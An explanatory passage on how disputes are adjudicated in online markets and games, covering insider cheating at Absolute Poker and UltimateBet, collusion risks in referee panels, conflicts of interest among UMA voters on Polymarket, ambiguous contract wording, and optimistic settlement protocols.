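- Who pays, and does the pay depend on the ruling? A flat fee is safer than a reward for a particular result. UMA rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, which comes to the same thing as rewarding accuracy only when the majority is right.
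- Who may hold a stake in the outcome? A ban on conflicts of interest also needs some means of detecting them, since an adjudicator can bet through a second account.
- Who sees the evidence? Each side should see what the adjudicator sees, except where this would expose something like an anti-cheating method. Someone outside the company should be able to inspect the operator's own records.
- Does the adjudicator publish reasons? With reasons, outsiders can check whether similar cases get similar rulings. A bare count of votes tells them very little.
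- Who can remove the adjudicator, and on what grounds? Removal for misconduct protects participants, whereas removal for an unwelcome ruling makes the adjudicator dependent on whoever holds that power.

Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake, because one bad answer can outweigh five good ones. For example, a company's salaried staff may publish careful reasons for every ruling, but those reasons don't help a poker player if a staff member is also playing at the table.

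### Insiders at the poker table

An online poker site deals the cards, so its computers hold every player's hidden hand. It also investigates complaints of cheating. Players therefore have to trust that nobody inside the company plays while looking at their cards, as insiders at two sites did in the 2000s.

In September 2007 an account called Potripper won a $1,000-entry tournament on Absolute Poker. Its opponents thought it had played as if it could see their cards, and the runner-up asked the company for a record of the hands. Such a record normally leaves out other players' hidden cards. The file Absolute Poker sent included everyone's cards and the IP addresses of people who had watched the table.

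Players on the poker forum Two Plus Two examined the file and found that Potripper had folded its first two hands before an observer joined the table. It then played nearly every hand, but folded when an opponent had a very strong one. The observer could apparently see everyone's cards and tell Potripper what they were. The players traced the observer's account to the company.

Absolute Poker first said it had found no security breach, then admitted in October that an insider had seen players' cards. The Kahnawake Gaming Commission, which licensed the site from a Mohawk territory near Montreal, fined it $500,000.

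Players at UltimateBet, a site under the same ownership, found evidence of cheating without a leaked file. In early 2008 they pooled records of their own games and compared the winnings of an account called NioNio with those of other regular players. NioNio had won far too fast for luck or skill to explain. UltimateBet later confirmed that people connected with its previous owners had used hidden code to read opponents' cards. The commission concluded that the cheating had lasted more than three years and fined the site $1.5 million. Players received more than $20 million in refunds.

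The statistical method worked because the cheats won so much. Suppose a player's results vary with a standard deviation of 90 big blinds (the larger compulsory bet) per 100 hands, a plausible figure for no-limit poker. Over 3,000 hands, the standard deviation is 90 × √30, or about 490 big blinds. A cheat who wins 100 big blinds per 100 hands is then 3,000 ahead, about six standard deviations above a player who breaks even. A cheat who wins only 10 per 100 hands is 300 ahead, which is well within ordinary luck. It would take about 73,000 hands for that cheat to be even three standard deviations ahead. Players who rely on their own records will therefore miss an insider who wins this slowly, but an outside auditor who can see which accounts opened the hidden cards could catch one after a single hand.

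Both sites did worst on the checklist's questions about stakes and evidence. Insiders had money at stake, and at Absolute Poker the players saw the decisive evidence only because the company sent the wrong file. The outside regulator, a commission set up by the council of Kahnawake, was also a weaker safeguard than it looked. A former grand chief of Kahnawake owned the company that both sites belonged to. The commission punished the sites, but only after the players had found the cheating themselves.

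### Drawing referees from people who may collude

A game can choose referees from among its players so that an operator with a stake in the outcome doesn't make the rulings. *Secure referee selection for fair and responsive peer to peer gaming* (Webb, Soh and Trahan, 2008) presents two algorithms for selecting referees in large online games that run on the players' own machines instead of a central server. Referees in such a game simulate and check what happens, so a group of corrupt referees could take control of a region of the game world. The algorithms keep the probability of this below a preset limit and also try to keep delays short and similar for all players. These aims can conflict, because the referees with the fastest connections to a given group of players form a smaller pool, which colluders might find easier to fill.

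The basic arithmetic is simple if the draw is random, the pool is large and a majority decides. Suppose 20% of the referees collude. A panel of three has a colluding majority when two or all three of its members are colluders, and the probability of this is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, or about 10%.

For a panel of seven, the same calculation covers four, five, six or seven colluders and gives about 3%.

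| Panel size | 20% of the pool colludes | 40% colludes | 60% colludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 10% | 35% | 65% |
| 7 | 3% | 29% | 71% |
| 11 | 1% | 25% | 75% |

If the example market sent its 150 daily disputes to panels of three, colluders would hold a majority in about 16 of them. Panels of seven would cut this to 5, but the market would need 1,050 votes a day instead of 450. Colluders do harm only when they care about the result, so an operator could reasonably use three referees for cheap items and seven for expensive ones.

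These figures make the panel look more reliable than it is, because they assume that honest referees never make mistakes. Suppose each honest referee independently gets one case in ten wrong, and the colluders always vote for the wrong ruling. Each vote is then wrong with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28%. The panel of three reaches the wrong result in about 19% of cases and the panel of seven in about 10%.

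Random selection fails when one person can hold many identities, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If a pool has 1,000 honest referees, someone who registers 250 extra accounts controls 20% of the enlarged pool, and someone who registers 1,000 controls half. Once an attacker controls more than half, a bigger panel makes matters worse, as the last column of the table shows, because a larger sample reflects the corrupted pool more closely. The Tribunal's level requirement gave some protection, since each false judge took many hours of play to create. The lifelong pseudonyms that Friedman and Resnick proposed would give more protection.

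Uneven turnout can also give colluders more seats than their share of the pool. If colluders always accept a case and honest referees accept only half the time, colluders who make up 20% of the pool fill a third of the seats. They then hold a majority on 26% of three-person panels and 17% of seven-person panels. Any system that lets referees pick their cases has this weakness, because the people most eager to judge a dispute may be those with something to gain from it. A draw can also fail if the parties learn who is on the panel early enough to offer bribes.

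Token voting removes the advantage of false identities, because a thousand tokens carry the same weight in one wallet as they do split across a hundred. But it gives the most influence to whoever owns the most tokens, and the token count doesn't show what else that owner has at stake.

### Who decides disputed bets on Polymarket

In 2026 journalists at three news organisations used public blockchain records to examine UMA's voters. The records show votes and bets by wallet, usually without names.

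Osipovich and Kessler (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* that nothing prevents token holders from voting on bets in which they have a stake. According to Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, the Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found that in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the outcome. The second figure matters more, because a voter with an account may have bet only on other markets.

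For Barron's, Devor randomly sampled 50 markets that UMA votes had resolved over a recent four-month period, and used an AI coding tool to query the blockchain data. In 36 of them, people with live bets on the market voted, and all of them voted in line with their bets.

The gap between one in five and 36 in 50 is too large to be sampling error. With a random sample of 50, the true share is probably between about 58% and 83%. The two analyses covered different periods, and they may have used different rules for tying a wallet to an account or defining a stake. Until someone reconciles them, it seems safest to conclude that conflicts of interest are common in these votes, without giving a precise figure.

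In *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, Bloomberg's Nicole and Pogkas measured how concentrated the voting tokens were. Their main result, quoted by Cross in *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market*, is that nine wallets supplied "roughly half of all UMA tokens that have voted" on Polymarket resolutions over three years. The Journal similarly found that the ten largest wallets had more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

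Nine wallets may not represent nine people, because one person can own several and a pooled wallet can vote on behalf of many. According to ReadOn, in *Strange Judges*, about 8% of votes in recent disputes come from UMA.rocks, a service that votes with other people's tokens and pays them a return.

Bloomberg also found that the nine wallets "essentially always voted together and for the winning position". A group with half the votes will nearly always win if it votes together, whether it judges well or badly. Voting together also doesn't prove a conspiracy, because large holders lose tokens when they vote with the minority and so have a reason to follow one another.

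Buying control of the vote would cost little compared with the bets. Devor put the market value of all UMA tokens at roughly $46 million, so half of them would cost $23 million at the quoted price. The Next Web's *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* reports that a set of bets on a peace deal between the United States and Iran had drawn more than $345 million in trading when it went into dispute. Control could cost more than $23 million because buying that many tokens would drive the price up, or less because an attacker needs only half of the tokens that actually vote. Trading volume overstates what a corrupt voter could win, since it counts the same contract each time it changes hands.

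### What a matching vote proves

A corrupt voter would vote in line with their bet, but many honest voters would too. One of Devor's cases was a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump told reporters that he had, but Chinese state media, which often report such calls, never confirmed it. Two voters in that dispute had bet on "No" and voted "No", but a token holder who sincerely doubted that the call took place would naturally do the same.

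Polymarket keeps trading open during a vote, so voters can also decide first and then buy the side they expect to win. The penalty for minority votes has a similar effect, since a voter who is good at guessing the majority will want to vote their tokens and bet their money on that side.

Still, a perfect record is slightly suspicious, because honest voters should sometimes conclude that they have lost a bet and vote against it. If this happened in one market out of ten, the chance of seeing no such case in 36 markets would be 0.9³⁶, or about 2%. If it happened in one out of twenty, the chance would be 16%. But voters who change their minds can sell their losing contracts before voting, and would then not count as having voted against a bet. Devor's sample therefore shows that conflicts of interest were widespread, but not how often they changed anyone's vote.

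Comparing voters with and without bets in the same dispute would give better evidence, using only bets placed before the dispute began. If both groups read the same rules and news but those with bets voted in line with their own bets, the pattern would be hard to explain without bias. Another sign of bias would be a voter who knowingly accepts a loss of tokens to support a larger bet.

### The replies from UMA and Polymarket

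Hart Lambur, UMA's founder, told Devor that the conflicted votes "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". But a vote count doesn't measure a voter's influence on others. In the Trump-Xi dispute, a voter with about 10% of the vote announced a "Yes" on Discord, where UMA's voters argue their cases, and the odds of "Yes" rose as high as 96.5% without any new reports of a call. When voters lose tokens for ending up in the minority, an early declaration by a large holder can sway even those who have no bet on the market.

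Polymarket replied that penalties create "strong financial disincentives to vote against a verifiable outcome", whatever else a voter owns. But the penalties fall on voters in the minority, whether or not their votes are false, so they do not deter voters who expect to win. Nor would they stop a voter who risks $1,000 in tokens to win $5,000 on a bet. Polymarket added that only 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote in the past 12 months. There were still 354 such votes in March alone.

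A voter known as Scout, whom UMA.rocks removed from its committee after allegations of manipulation, denied wrongdoing but admitted to regularly voting on bets while holding positions in them. Scout defended the practice by saying that voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research. This is probably partly true, since few people will study the wording of a contract for nothing. But it is a reason to pay adjudicators, which can be done without letting them bet.

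Polymarket could afford to pay panellists to decide its disputes. At $1,500 a case, the price of a domain-name panellist, March's 354 votes would have cost about $531,000. Polymarket handled $26.2 billion in trades in the first quarter of 2026, according to ReadOn, so three such months would cost about 0.006% of its volume. Harder cases would need larger fees, but even if fees were ten times as high and traders paid them, the charge would be about 0.06% of volume. Chepkova gives a legal reason for leaving disputes to outside token holders, as Polymarket has done since 2022. Doing so strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised offshore system beyond the reach of the American regulator.

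Polymarket can still intervene in its disputes under this arrangement. In the Trump-Xi case, it published a clarification that there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters then switched sides, and the market resolved to "No". In another case, Polymarket disagreed with the vote and refunded traders. Cross describes a $175.2 million market on whether MicroStrategy would sell any of its bitcoin, where the price of "Yes" fell from 81% to almost nothing after Polymarket issued a clarification. On the checklist's first question, Polymarket does not appoint the voters, but it can tell them how to read the contract while they are deciding.

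Polymarket and UMA's developer confirmed in 2025 that they planned to improve or replace the process. Eigen Labs, which was working on the update with them, has since told Bloomberg that the project is on pause. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, July 2026) reports on a new lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's way of deciding outcomes is open to manipulation.

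## Writing rules and gathering evidence the adjudicator can use

If Polymarket replaced UMA's voters with well-paid panellists who held no bets, the panellists would still have to decide whether a dark jacket and trousers count as a suit. Neutrality does not help an adjudicator choose between two readings that fit the rule equally well, or see evidence that exists only on a participant's computer.

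*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a voting system that takes money from voters who back a wrong outcome. Its security proofs have to exclude ambiguous contracts, because a voter cannot be wrong about a question that has no single right answer. Three Polymarket disputes show how a contract becomes ambiguous.

### Three contracts with two readings each

In 2025 traders could bet on whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, who had worn military-style clothes in public since the Russian invasion, would wear a suit before July. Under the rule, which Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces, "Yes" would win if he was photographed or filmed "wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June. The images had to be authentic and "taken and released within this market's timeframe". The rule named a consensus of credible reporting as the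 source but did not define a suit.

On 24 June Zelenskyy went to a NATO event in a jacket and trousers. According to Protos' *Polymarket suitgate*, they seemed to be made from the same fabric but had a less traditional shape than Western tailoring. Some who said the outfit was not a suit objected that it lacked a tie or a matching set, so people disagreed about whether the jacket and trousers matched.

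The "Yes" side argued that a suit jacket, collared shirt and suit trousers are a suit by most definitions. It also argued that the adjudicator did not need to look at the clothes. DL News, a crypto news site, quotes a member of UMA's community who said of the criteria that "they ask if the media believes it is a suit", and much of the media had used the word. The "No" side looked at the clothes and found the blazer too stylised. The contract allowed both approaches because it named an event and a source without stating which should prevail if reporters used a word loosely.

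Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* reports that "No" won with 93.25% of the vote against 5.44% for "Yes", and that the market closed on 8 July after $242 million in trading. UMA's voters do not issue a joint decision with reasons, so outsiders have to guess why they voted as they did. According to the guide, prices had followed earlier resolutions, and many "Yes" supporters may have been newcomers who did not know about them. If so, part of the rule was in past cases that the contract never mentioned.

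The Iran contract of 2026 did define its main term, a permanent peace deal. According to Accrue's *US x Iran permanent peace deal by...?*, this was any agreement explicitly indicating, in these or equivalent words, that hostilities between the United States and Iran "have ended or will permanently cease". Explicitly temporary agreements did not count. The two countries could meet the deadline by each signing or formally adopting a written agreement, or by both giving "clear public confirmation" that they had definitively reached one.

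On 14 June, a day before one of the deadlines, Donald Trump wrote that the deal was "now complete". The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that Iran's Supreme National Security Council later confirmed a memorandum of understanding. The memorandum declared an "immediate and permanent end to military operations", but Calcalist's *Was the Iran deal real?* reports that the document also committed both sides to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days.

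Traders disagreed about what the 60 days applied to. Critics quoted by The Block described a 60-day ceasefire, which would be explicitly temporary and so would not meet the definition. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*, mentions a 60-day reopening of the Strait of Hormuz. If the 60 days covered only the strait and the talks on matters such as Iran's nuclear programme, the end to the fighting could still be permanent, and the memorandum would meet the definition.

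They also disagreed about timing. Ynetnews' *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket’s Iran deal ruling* puts the official signing on 17 June, two days after the deadline, so the case for "Yes" had to rely on public confirmation. Omer Aganihu, who lost about $2,300, argued that the American government never issued a clear statement and that Iran withdrew its own before the deadline. Supporters of "Yes" replied that Trump's post and the Iranian council's announcement were the confirmation the rule required.

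UMA's voters settled the 15 June contract as "Yes". More than 99% of the voting power had backed that outcome by 17 June, when Trump told reporters that if he didn't like the memorandum, "we'll go back to shooting at them". His remark came after the deadline, and it doesn't prove the agreement was temporary, since a government can also break a permanent one. The ruling looks easier to defend on permanence than on timing. The voters gave no written reasons, so nobody can tell how they dealt with the missing signature.

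Aganihu also calculated that seven of the 565 voters held 50.3% of the voting power, and concluded that they had effectively decided the result. But if 99% of the voting power went to "Yes", so did about 98% of what the other 558 voters held. The outcome would have been the same if the seven hadn't voted, unless the smaller voters were copying them. Losing bettors have threatened to sue.

The third contract covered bitcoin sales by MicroStrategy, now called Strategy, which holds more than 800,000 bitcoin. The price of "Yes" collapsed within seconds of a clarification from Polymarket. The contract had the simplest rule of the three, that "Yes" would win if the company "sells any of its Bitcoin by 11:59 PM ET" on the date in the title. Orrery's *MicroStrategy sells any Bitcoin by June 30, 2026?* reproduces this wording, which was used across the series. The main sources were information from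 the company and on-chain data, the public record of bitcoin transfers.

On 1 June the company disclosed that it had sold 32 bitcoin between 26 and 31 May. Galaxy (2026), a crypto finance company that held "Yes" shares in the May contract, describes what followed:

1. The price of "Yes" for the 31 May deadline jumped from 10% to about 80%. One trader bought around 700,000 shares at roughly 76 cents each, or about $530,000 worth.
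2. At 1 pm Polymarket posted "additional context". Nothing had confirmed a sale within the timeframe, it wrote, and "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify."
3. Traders twice proposed "No", and others twice disputed it. UMA's voters then settled the contract as "No" on 3 June.

The clarification supplied the only public grounds for the ruling. Galaxy argues that the rule concerned the date of the sale and that Polymarket changed it afterwards. Galaxy concedes that there is a good-faith case for "No", because a market cannot easily settle on information that did not exist at its cut-off. Galaxy's financial interest is a reason for caution, but the suit contract supports its reading. That contract required the images to be *released* in time, so Polymarket knew how to write a disclosure deadline, but it did not include one in the Strategy contract.

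Such clarifications do not officially bind UMA's voters, but Galaxy reports that the voters have never overturned one. Two traders sued Polymarket on 3 July for breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

Automatic settlement would not have removed the ambiguity, because somebody still has to decide when the software checks the data. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) describes how Hyperliquid, a crypto exchange, uses software to settle each contract against a data source fixed in advance. A program that checked Strategy's filings at midnight on 31 May would have found no sale, but a day later it would have found one.

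### Whether the wording predicts a dispute

These three cases are famous because they went wrong, so they may overstate how much careful drafting helps. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) used a broader sample of 549 disputed Polymarket markets and 549 randomly chosen undisputed ones. It gave four language models the rule text, timestamps and 12 worked examples, and asked them to predict which markets would be disputed.

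| Model | Accuracy | Share of disputed markets it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 34% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 54% | 34% |
| Qwen Max | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 26% |

Random guessing would score 50%. Even the best model missed two-thirds of the disputed markets and wrongly flagged about a fifth of the undisputed ones. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from outside events, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation, and that clear wording plays no decisive role.

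The test shows that an operator could not have relied on these models, all from 2025 or earlier, to screen its contracts, but it is much weaker evidence that drafting doesn't matter. An ambiguous word causes trouble only if something happens that falls between its meanings. If Zelenskyy had stayed in military clothes until July, the suit contract would have counted as a quiet market. The Strategy series is an even clearer case, because the contracts for 30 June and 31 December had the same rule as the one for 31 May but settled as "Yes" without a dispute, since the disclosure came before their deadlines. No reader of the rule could have predicted which of the three would be disputed without knowing when the company would sell and when it would announce the sale.

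GPT-4o's 40% score is more than six standard errors below chance, which is too far to be bad luck. Reversing all its answers would have given a score of 60%, higher than any model in the test. Something in the text or the timestamps therefore distinguished the two groups, though it may have been the type of market rather than the clarity of the wording. A better test of drafting would be to write two versions of a rule for the same event, assign traders to them at random and count the disputes.

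Many disputes arise because someone tries to settle a market too early. Liu and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes recorded before June 2026 by their final decision. In 1,792 (54%), voters decided it was too early to settle the market. "Yes" won 25%, "No" won 19%, and in 2% the answer was unknown. Liu and colleagues treat the premature cases as mostly harmless mistakes, but in one market, on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States, a premature "Yes" became final.

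This figure puts a limit on what Wen's models could have achieved. If 54% of their disputed markets also involved premature proposals unrelated to ambiguity, a perfect detector of ambiguous rules would catch only the other 46%. Its accuracy would be 73%, even with no false alarms.

Premature proposals are also easier to prevent than ambiguity. In a contract on whether something will happen by a deadline, "No" can hardly be right until the deadline has passed, so software can refuse a "No" before then. An early "Yes" is harder to refuse because the event may happen at any time. Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the 1,792 premature proposals were of each kind, so it is hard to estimate how many this check would prevent.

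### Giving a referee something to check

Adjudicators in a prediction market can usually look for evidence after the event, in filings and news reports, but those in an online game often can't. When players' computers exchange moves directly, with no central server, the only record of a match may be on the machines of the people disputing it. Designers of such games have therefore tried to produce evidence during play.

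One cheat depends on timing. A player with a supposedly slow connection waits for everyone else's move and then picks the best reply. In 2001 Nathaniel Baughman and Brian Levine, in *Cheat-Proof Playout for Centralized and Distributed Online Games*, proposed that players commit to their moves before anyone reveals one. With two standard precautions added, a random number and digital signatures, a round goes like this:

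1. Each player chooses a move, attaches a long random number, and runs both through a hash function. This produces a short fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work out the move.
2. Each player signs the fingerprint and sends it to the others.
3. Once all the fingerprints have arrived, the players reveal their moves and random numbers.
4. Everyone recomputes the fingerprints. If one doesn't match, that player has changed the move.

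Without the random number, an opponent could compute the fingerprints of "attack", "defend" and "retreat" and see which one matched. Because the fingerprint and the move are both signed, an opponent who complains can hand them to the referee, who can check them without having to trust either player.

The method slows the game because each round needs two exchanges of messages and proceeds at the pace of the slowest player. If a message takes a tenth of a second to arrive, the game can run at most five rounds a second. Baughman and Levine reduced the delay by letting players move independently while their characters were too far apart to affect each other.

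A player can also look at the others' moves and then refuse to reveal their own. This is the fair exchange problem again, and cryptography cannot be used to distinguish a deliberate refusal from a broken connection. The game needs a rule, for example that a player who fails to reveal within ten seconds forfeits the round, but this will sometimes punish an honest player with bad internet.

Commitments prove that a player did not change a move, but not that the move was legal. For that, a referee has to know the state of the game. In 2007 Webb, Soh and Lau proposed the Referee Anti-Cheat Scheme, or RACS, which works roughly as follows:

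1. Players send each update directly to one another, and a copy to a trusted referee.
2. The referee runs its own simulation of the game from these copies and checks whether each update is possible.
3. If a player's updates stop reaching an opponent, the two can communicate through the referee instead.
4. If the players' versions of the game differ, the referee's version counts, and the referee can remove a cheat.

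While the players agree, a RACS referee sends far less traffic than a central server. With 20 players, a server that relays every update separately receives 20 messages a round and sends 380. The referee also receives 20 but sends little.

A later design, the Trust-Verify Game Protocol of 2024, sends the game state to an outside referee through a separate channel, so checking need not delay play. But if the data come from a player's own computer, a modified program could send the referee a false record that hides cheating. The referee therefore needs a second record, from an opponent or a server, to compare it with.

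A referee who receives everything during play can also see every hidden card, as the insiders at Absolute Poker could. Players can avoid this by sending only digital fingerprints of their data during the game and revealing the data afterwards. The referee then can't stop an illegal move when it happens, so this suits a poker tournament with delayed payouts better than a shooting game.

These are research designs, and most large commercial games avoid the problem by running on the operator's own servers. More recently, commit-and-reveal has also been used in adjudication itself. Liu and colleagues note that UMA's token holders vote this way, first submitting hidden votes and then revealing them, which makes it harder to copy the majority. But a ruling has to wait for the end of a fixed voting period even when the result is already certain. Secrecy also doesn't stop a large holder from announcing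 a vote on Discord, as happened in the dispute over Trump's call with Xi.

### A drafting checklist

An operator can deal with most of these problems before anyone bets, plays or buys.

- Name the source, and specify whether it decides the question or is only evidence about it. For the suit contract, a usable rule would have been: "Yes" wins if at least three of five listed news agencies describe the clothes as a suit in their own words. This might offend tailors, but two strangers could apply it and get the same answer.
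- Give the cut-off as a date, time and time zone, together with the earliest moment at which anyone may propose each outcome.
- Separate the date of the event from the date of its disclosure. Galaxy recommends labelling every contract as event-based or confirmation-based when it opens. An event-based contract also needs a last date for evidence to arrive. If the Strategy contract had allowed a week for disclosures, the filing of 1 June would have settled it, and at an interest rate of 5% a week's delay costs a winner about a tenth of a cent per dollar.
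- State who loses if the evidence is missing. In the example market, a seller without a delivery record might lose a claim of non-delivery, while a buyer who reports a broken camera without sending a photograph might lose that one. Each burden should fall on the person who could most easily have kept the proof.
- Keep the logs for longer than the slowest cheat takes to come to light. The cheating at UltimateBet lasted more than three years, so a poker site that deleted its records after 90 days would have destroyed most of the evidence. Privacy law may limit how long an operator can keep personal data, which is a reason to decide in advance which records matter. The operator should also give an outsider a daily fingerprint of the log, so that it cannot quietly edit the file after a complaint.

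No drafter will foresee every case, so the contract also needs a rule about clarifications. Liu and colleagues recommend timely clarifications, while Galaxy would forbid any that change the standard of evidence after traders have placed bets. An operator could mostly satisfy both by clarifying a rule freely until an event occurs that the clarification would affect. After that, the adjudicator should work from the original text and, if it truly supports two answers, cancel the contract and refund what each trader paid. Refunds would disappoint whoever was about to win, but traders would have known when they bought that a refund was possible.

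## Settling by default and judging only what is challenged

In the example market, 9,850 of each day's 10,000 deals end without a dispute. An adjudicator who examined every deal would spend almost all their time confirming what both sides already accept. The operator can let a proposed outcome stand unless somebody objects within a set time. Designers call such systems optimistic because they treat a claim as true until someone disputes it.

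### A third party that acts only on complaint

The name comes from cryptography. Two strangers cannot guarantee a fair exchange without a third party, but in *Optimistic Protocols for Fair Exchange* (1997) Asokan, Schunter and Waidner showed that the third party can stay out of any exchange in which both sides behave. Asokan and Waidner later worked out a version with Victor Shoup for two people who are signing a contract. In simplified form it goes like this:

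1. Alice encrypts her signature so that only the third party can open it. She sends it to Bob with a mathematical proof that the encrypted text really contains her signature on the contract.
2. Bob checks the proof and sends Alice his own signature.
3. Alice sends Bob her signature in readable form.
4. If she doesn't, Bob gives the third party the encrypted copy and his own signature. The third party opens the copy for Bob and forwards his signature to Alice.

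Bob cannot skip step 2 and get Alice's signature without giving his own, because he has to hand his over in step 4. But if he stops responding after step 1, Alice doesn't know whether he will complete the contract later, so she can ask the third party to cancel it. If Bob has already collected her signature, she receives his. If he hasn't, the third party will refuse to give him hers when he asks.

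The third party must still be honest and reachable, but it no longer has to handle every deal, a requirement that was Micali's main complaint about trusted parties. The method depends on complaints that a machine can check, in this case by testing whether the encrypted copy opens to a valid signature. No such test can establish whether a camera arrived broken or whether two governments have reached an agreement. Instead of proof, systems that settle those questions by default rely on money, which the person who proposes an outcome and anyone who challenges it must each post as a bond.

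### From proposal to payout on Polymarket

Polymarket settles most bets on its international site this way. UMA's token holders, some of whom have bet on the results, come in only at the end of a process that usually stops much earlier. Polymarket and UMA describe these steps:

1. Once the outcome is known, a proposer names the winning side and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone then has two hours to challenge the proposal by posting a bond of the same size. If nobody does, the market pays out. The proposer gets the bond back with a reward, which PolymarketGuide's *UMA Oracle* puts at $2.
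3. A first challenge opens a second round, with a new proposal and a new window.
4. If somebody challenges the second proposal too, UMA's token holders decide the market. The two sides first have 24 to 48 hours to post evidence on Discord.
5. Voters have 24 hours to submit hidden votes and another 24 to reveal them. Only staked tokens count, meaning those that their owners have locked up in UMA's system. An outcome wins when 65% of all staked tokens back it, and if none reaches that share, the vote moves to the next round.
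6. Whoever was wrong about the proposal loses the bond, and a successful challenger receives half of the proposer's. Voters who backed another outcome, or did not vote, lose 0.1% of their stake to those who voted with the majority.

An unchallenged market settles in about two hours, while one that goes to a vote takes four to six days. Bets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall over a set period skip this process because a program settles them by comparing two prices from a data feed.

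According to Polymarket, the second round keeps a single mistaken or malicious challenge from holding up a market for days. UMA's voters still rule on the first dispute, but the market resolves according to the newer round, says OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that audited the latest version of the software. The first vote therefore decides only who loses a bond. In principle, voters could uphold the first proposal days after the market had paid out the other way.

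By Baum and Laux's causal test, a challenger is a switch, since the money is paid out if nobody acts. But nobody is assigned to watch, so Polymarket's markets have a human on the loop only when someone with the $750 needed to challenge happens to look during the two-hour challenge window.

The penalty for a wrong vote is small. Someone with $1 million staked loses $1,000, and a group large enough to decide the vote loses nothing. UMA's *FAQs* say that "the real security comes from the economic incentive to protect the system". The argument is that corrupt voters would destroy the value of their own tokens, which they cannot withdraw for a week. The 65% rule adds some protection because a group with half of the staked tokens cannot force a result by itself, although anyone with slightly more than 35% can block one.

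### Who may propose

Until September 2025, anyone could propose an outcome for a Polymarket market. Newcomers often proposed too early, losing their bonds and delaying the market by up to four days, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025). A June 2025 plan to raise the cost of proposing drew heavy criticism. PolymarketGuide's *Who is the Oracle Really For?* recounts opponents' argument that Polymarket could discourage careless proposals for free by removing the "Propose Resolution" button.

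*UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) instead proposed a version of the system that Polymarket would manage itself, and UMA approved it on 6 August. Polymarket can now restrict proposals in any market to a list of approved addresses. The first list had 37 addresses. They belonged to staff of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA, and to users who had made more than 20 proposals with an accuracy above 95%. The Block reported that critics saw the change as a step towards centralisation and argued that clearer contracts would prevent more disputes.

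The figures suggest that the list worked. PolymarketGuide's *The Proposer Whitelist* reports that in the three months before Risk Labs announced the list, the addresses on it made 96% of all proposals and got 99.7% of them right, while other proposers got 85.8% right. The others therefore made about two-thirds of the mistakes with only 4% of the proposals. If the listed proposers had handled everything at their usual accuracy, mistakes would have fallen by about 65%.

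UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports a 59% fall between August and the five weeks after 5 September, and a 68% fall in disputes. The later markets may have been easier, which a single before-and-after comparison cannot rule out. Still, the fall is close to that expected from the earlier accuracy figures, so the list probably caused most of it.

UMA soon lowered the requirement to five proposals with 95% accuracy over six months, and the list grew to 156 addresses in October and 177 in November. UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist* still has roughly this rule, with monthly updates, but now requires more than 95% accuracy. Someone with only five proposals must therefore get all five right. A proposer with the outsiders' accuracy of 85.8% would do this by luck 47% of the time, but would get 20 in a row right only 5% of the time. The monthly update should eventually remove such proposers,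 but only after their mistakes have wasted somebody's time.

Most Polymarket markets accept proposals only from whitelisted proposers, according to PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist*, although Polymarket's documentation still says anyone can propose. Newcomers have to build a record on the markets that remain open to everyone, but anyone may still challenge a proposal.

The software that OpenZeppelin audited in July 2026 gives trusted parties more control. UMA's team opens each request and chooses its bond and challenge window. If the window closes without a challenge, only an approved "resolver" can complete the settlement, and the code sets no deadline for doing so. By the causal test, the resolver is a gate, because nobody gets paid until it acts. The auditors also found that a window set for a particular market stays in force even if UMA later raises the minimum length. The developers did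 not change this and said that staff would correct old settings by hand.

### How often anyone objects

Published dispute rates for this system differ by a factor of six. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs Polymarket's history from blockchain records up to 1 September 2026, which lets us see why.

| Who reports it | Rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
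| UMA, August 2025 | About 1.3% | Disputes before the list of approved proposers |
| UMA, current documentation | 0.2% | Requests that went to dispute resolution |
| Jia and colleagues | 0.2% | 4,334 disputes out of 2,123,464 proposals |
| Jia and colleagues | Under 1% | 2,358 disputed markets among those UMA settled |
| Polymarket, to Barron's | 0.21% | Markets that led to a vote in the past 12 months |

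A market that traders challenge twice counts as two disputes but only one disputed market, so the numbers in Jia's two rows should differ. The gap between 1.3% and 0.2% has other causes. If the approved list cut disputes by 68% and the number of proposals held steady, the rate would have fallen from 1.3% to about 0.4%. A change in the mix of markets probably explains the rest. In mid-2025 UMA cited thousands of proposals a month, so most of the 2.1 million must have come later. Sports results and cryptocurrency prices are the two largest categories in Jia's data, and their outcomes are rarely open to argument.

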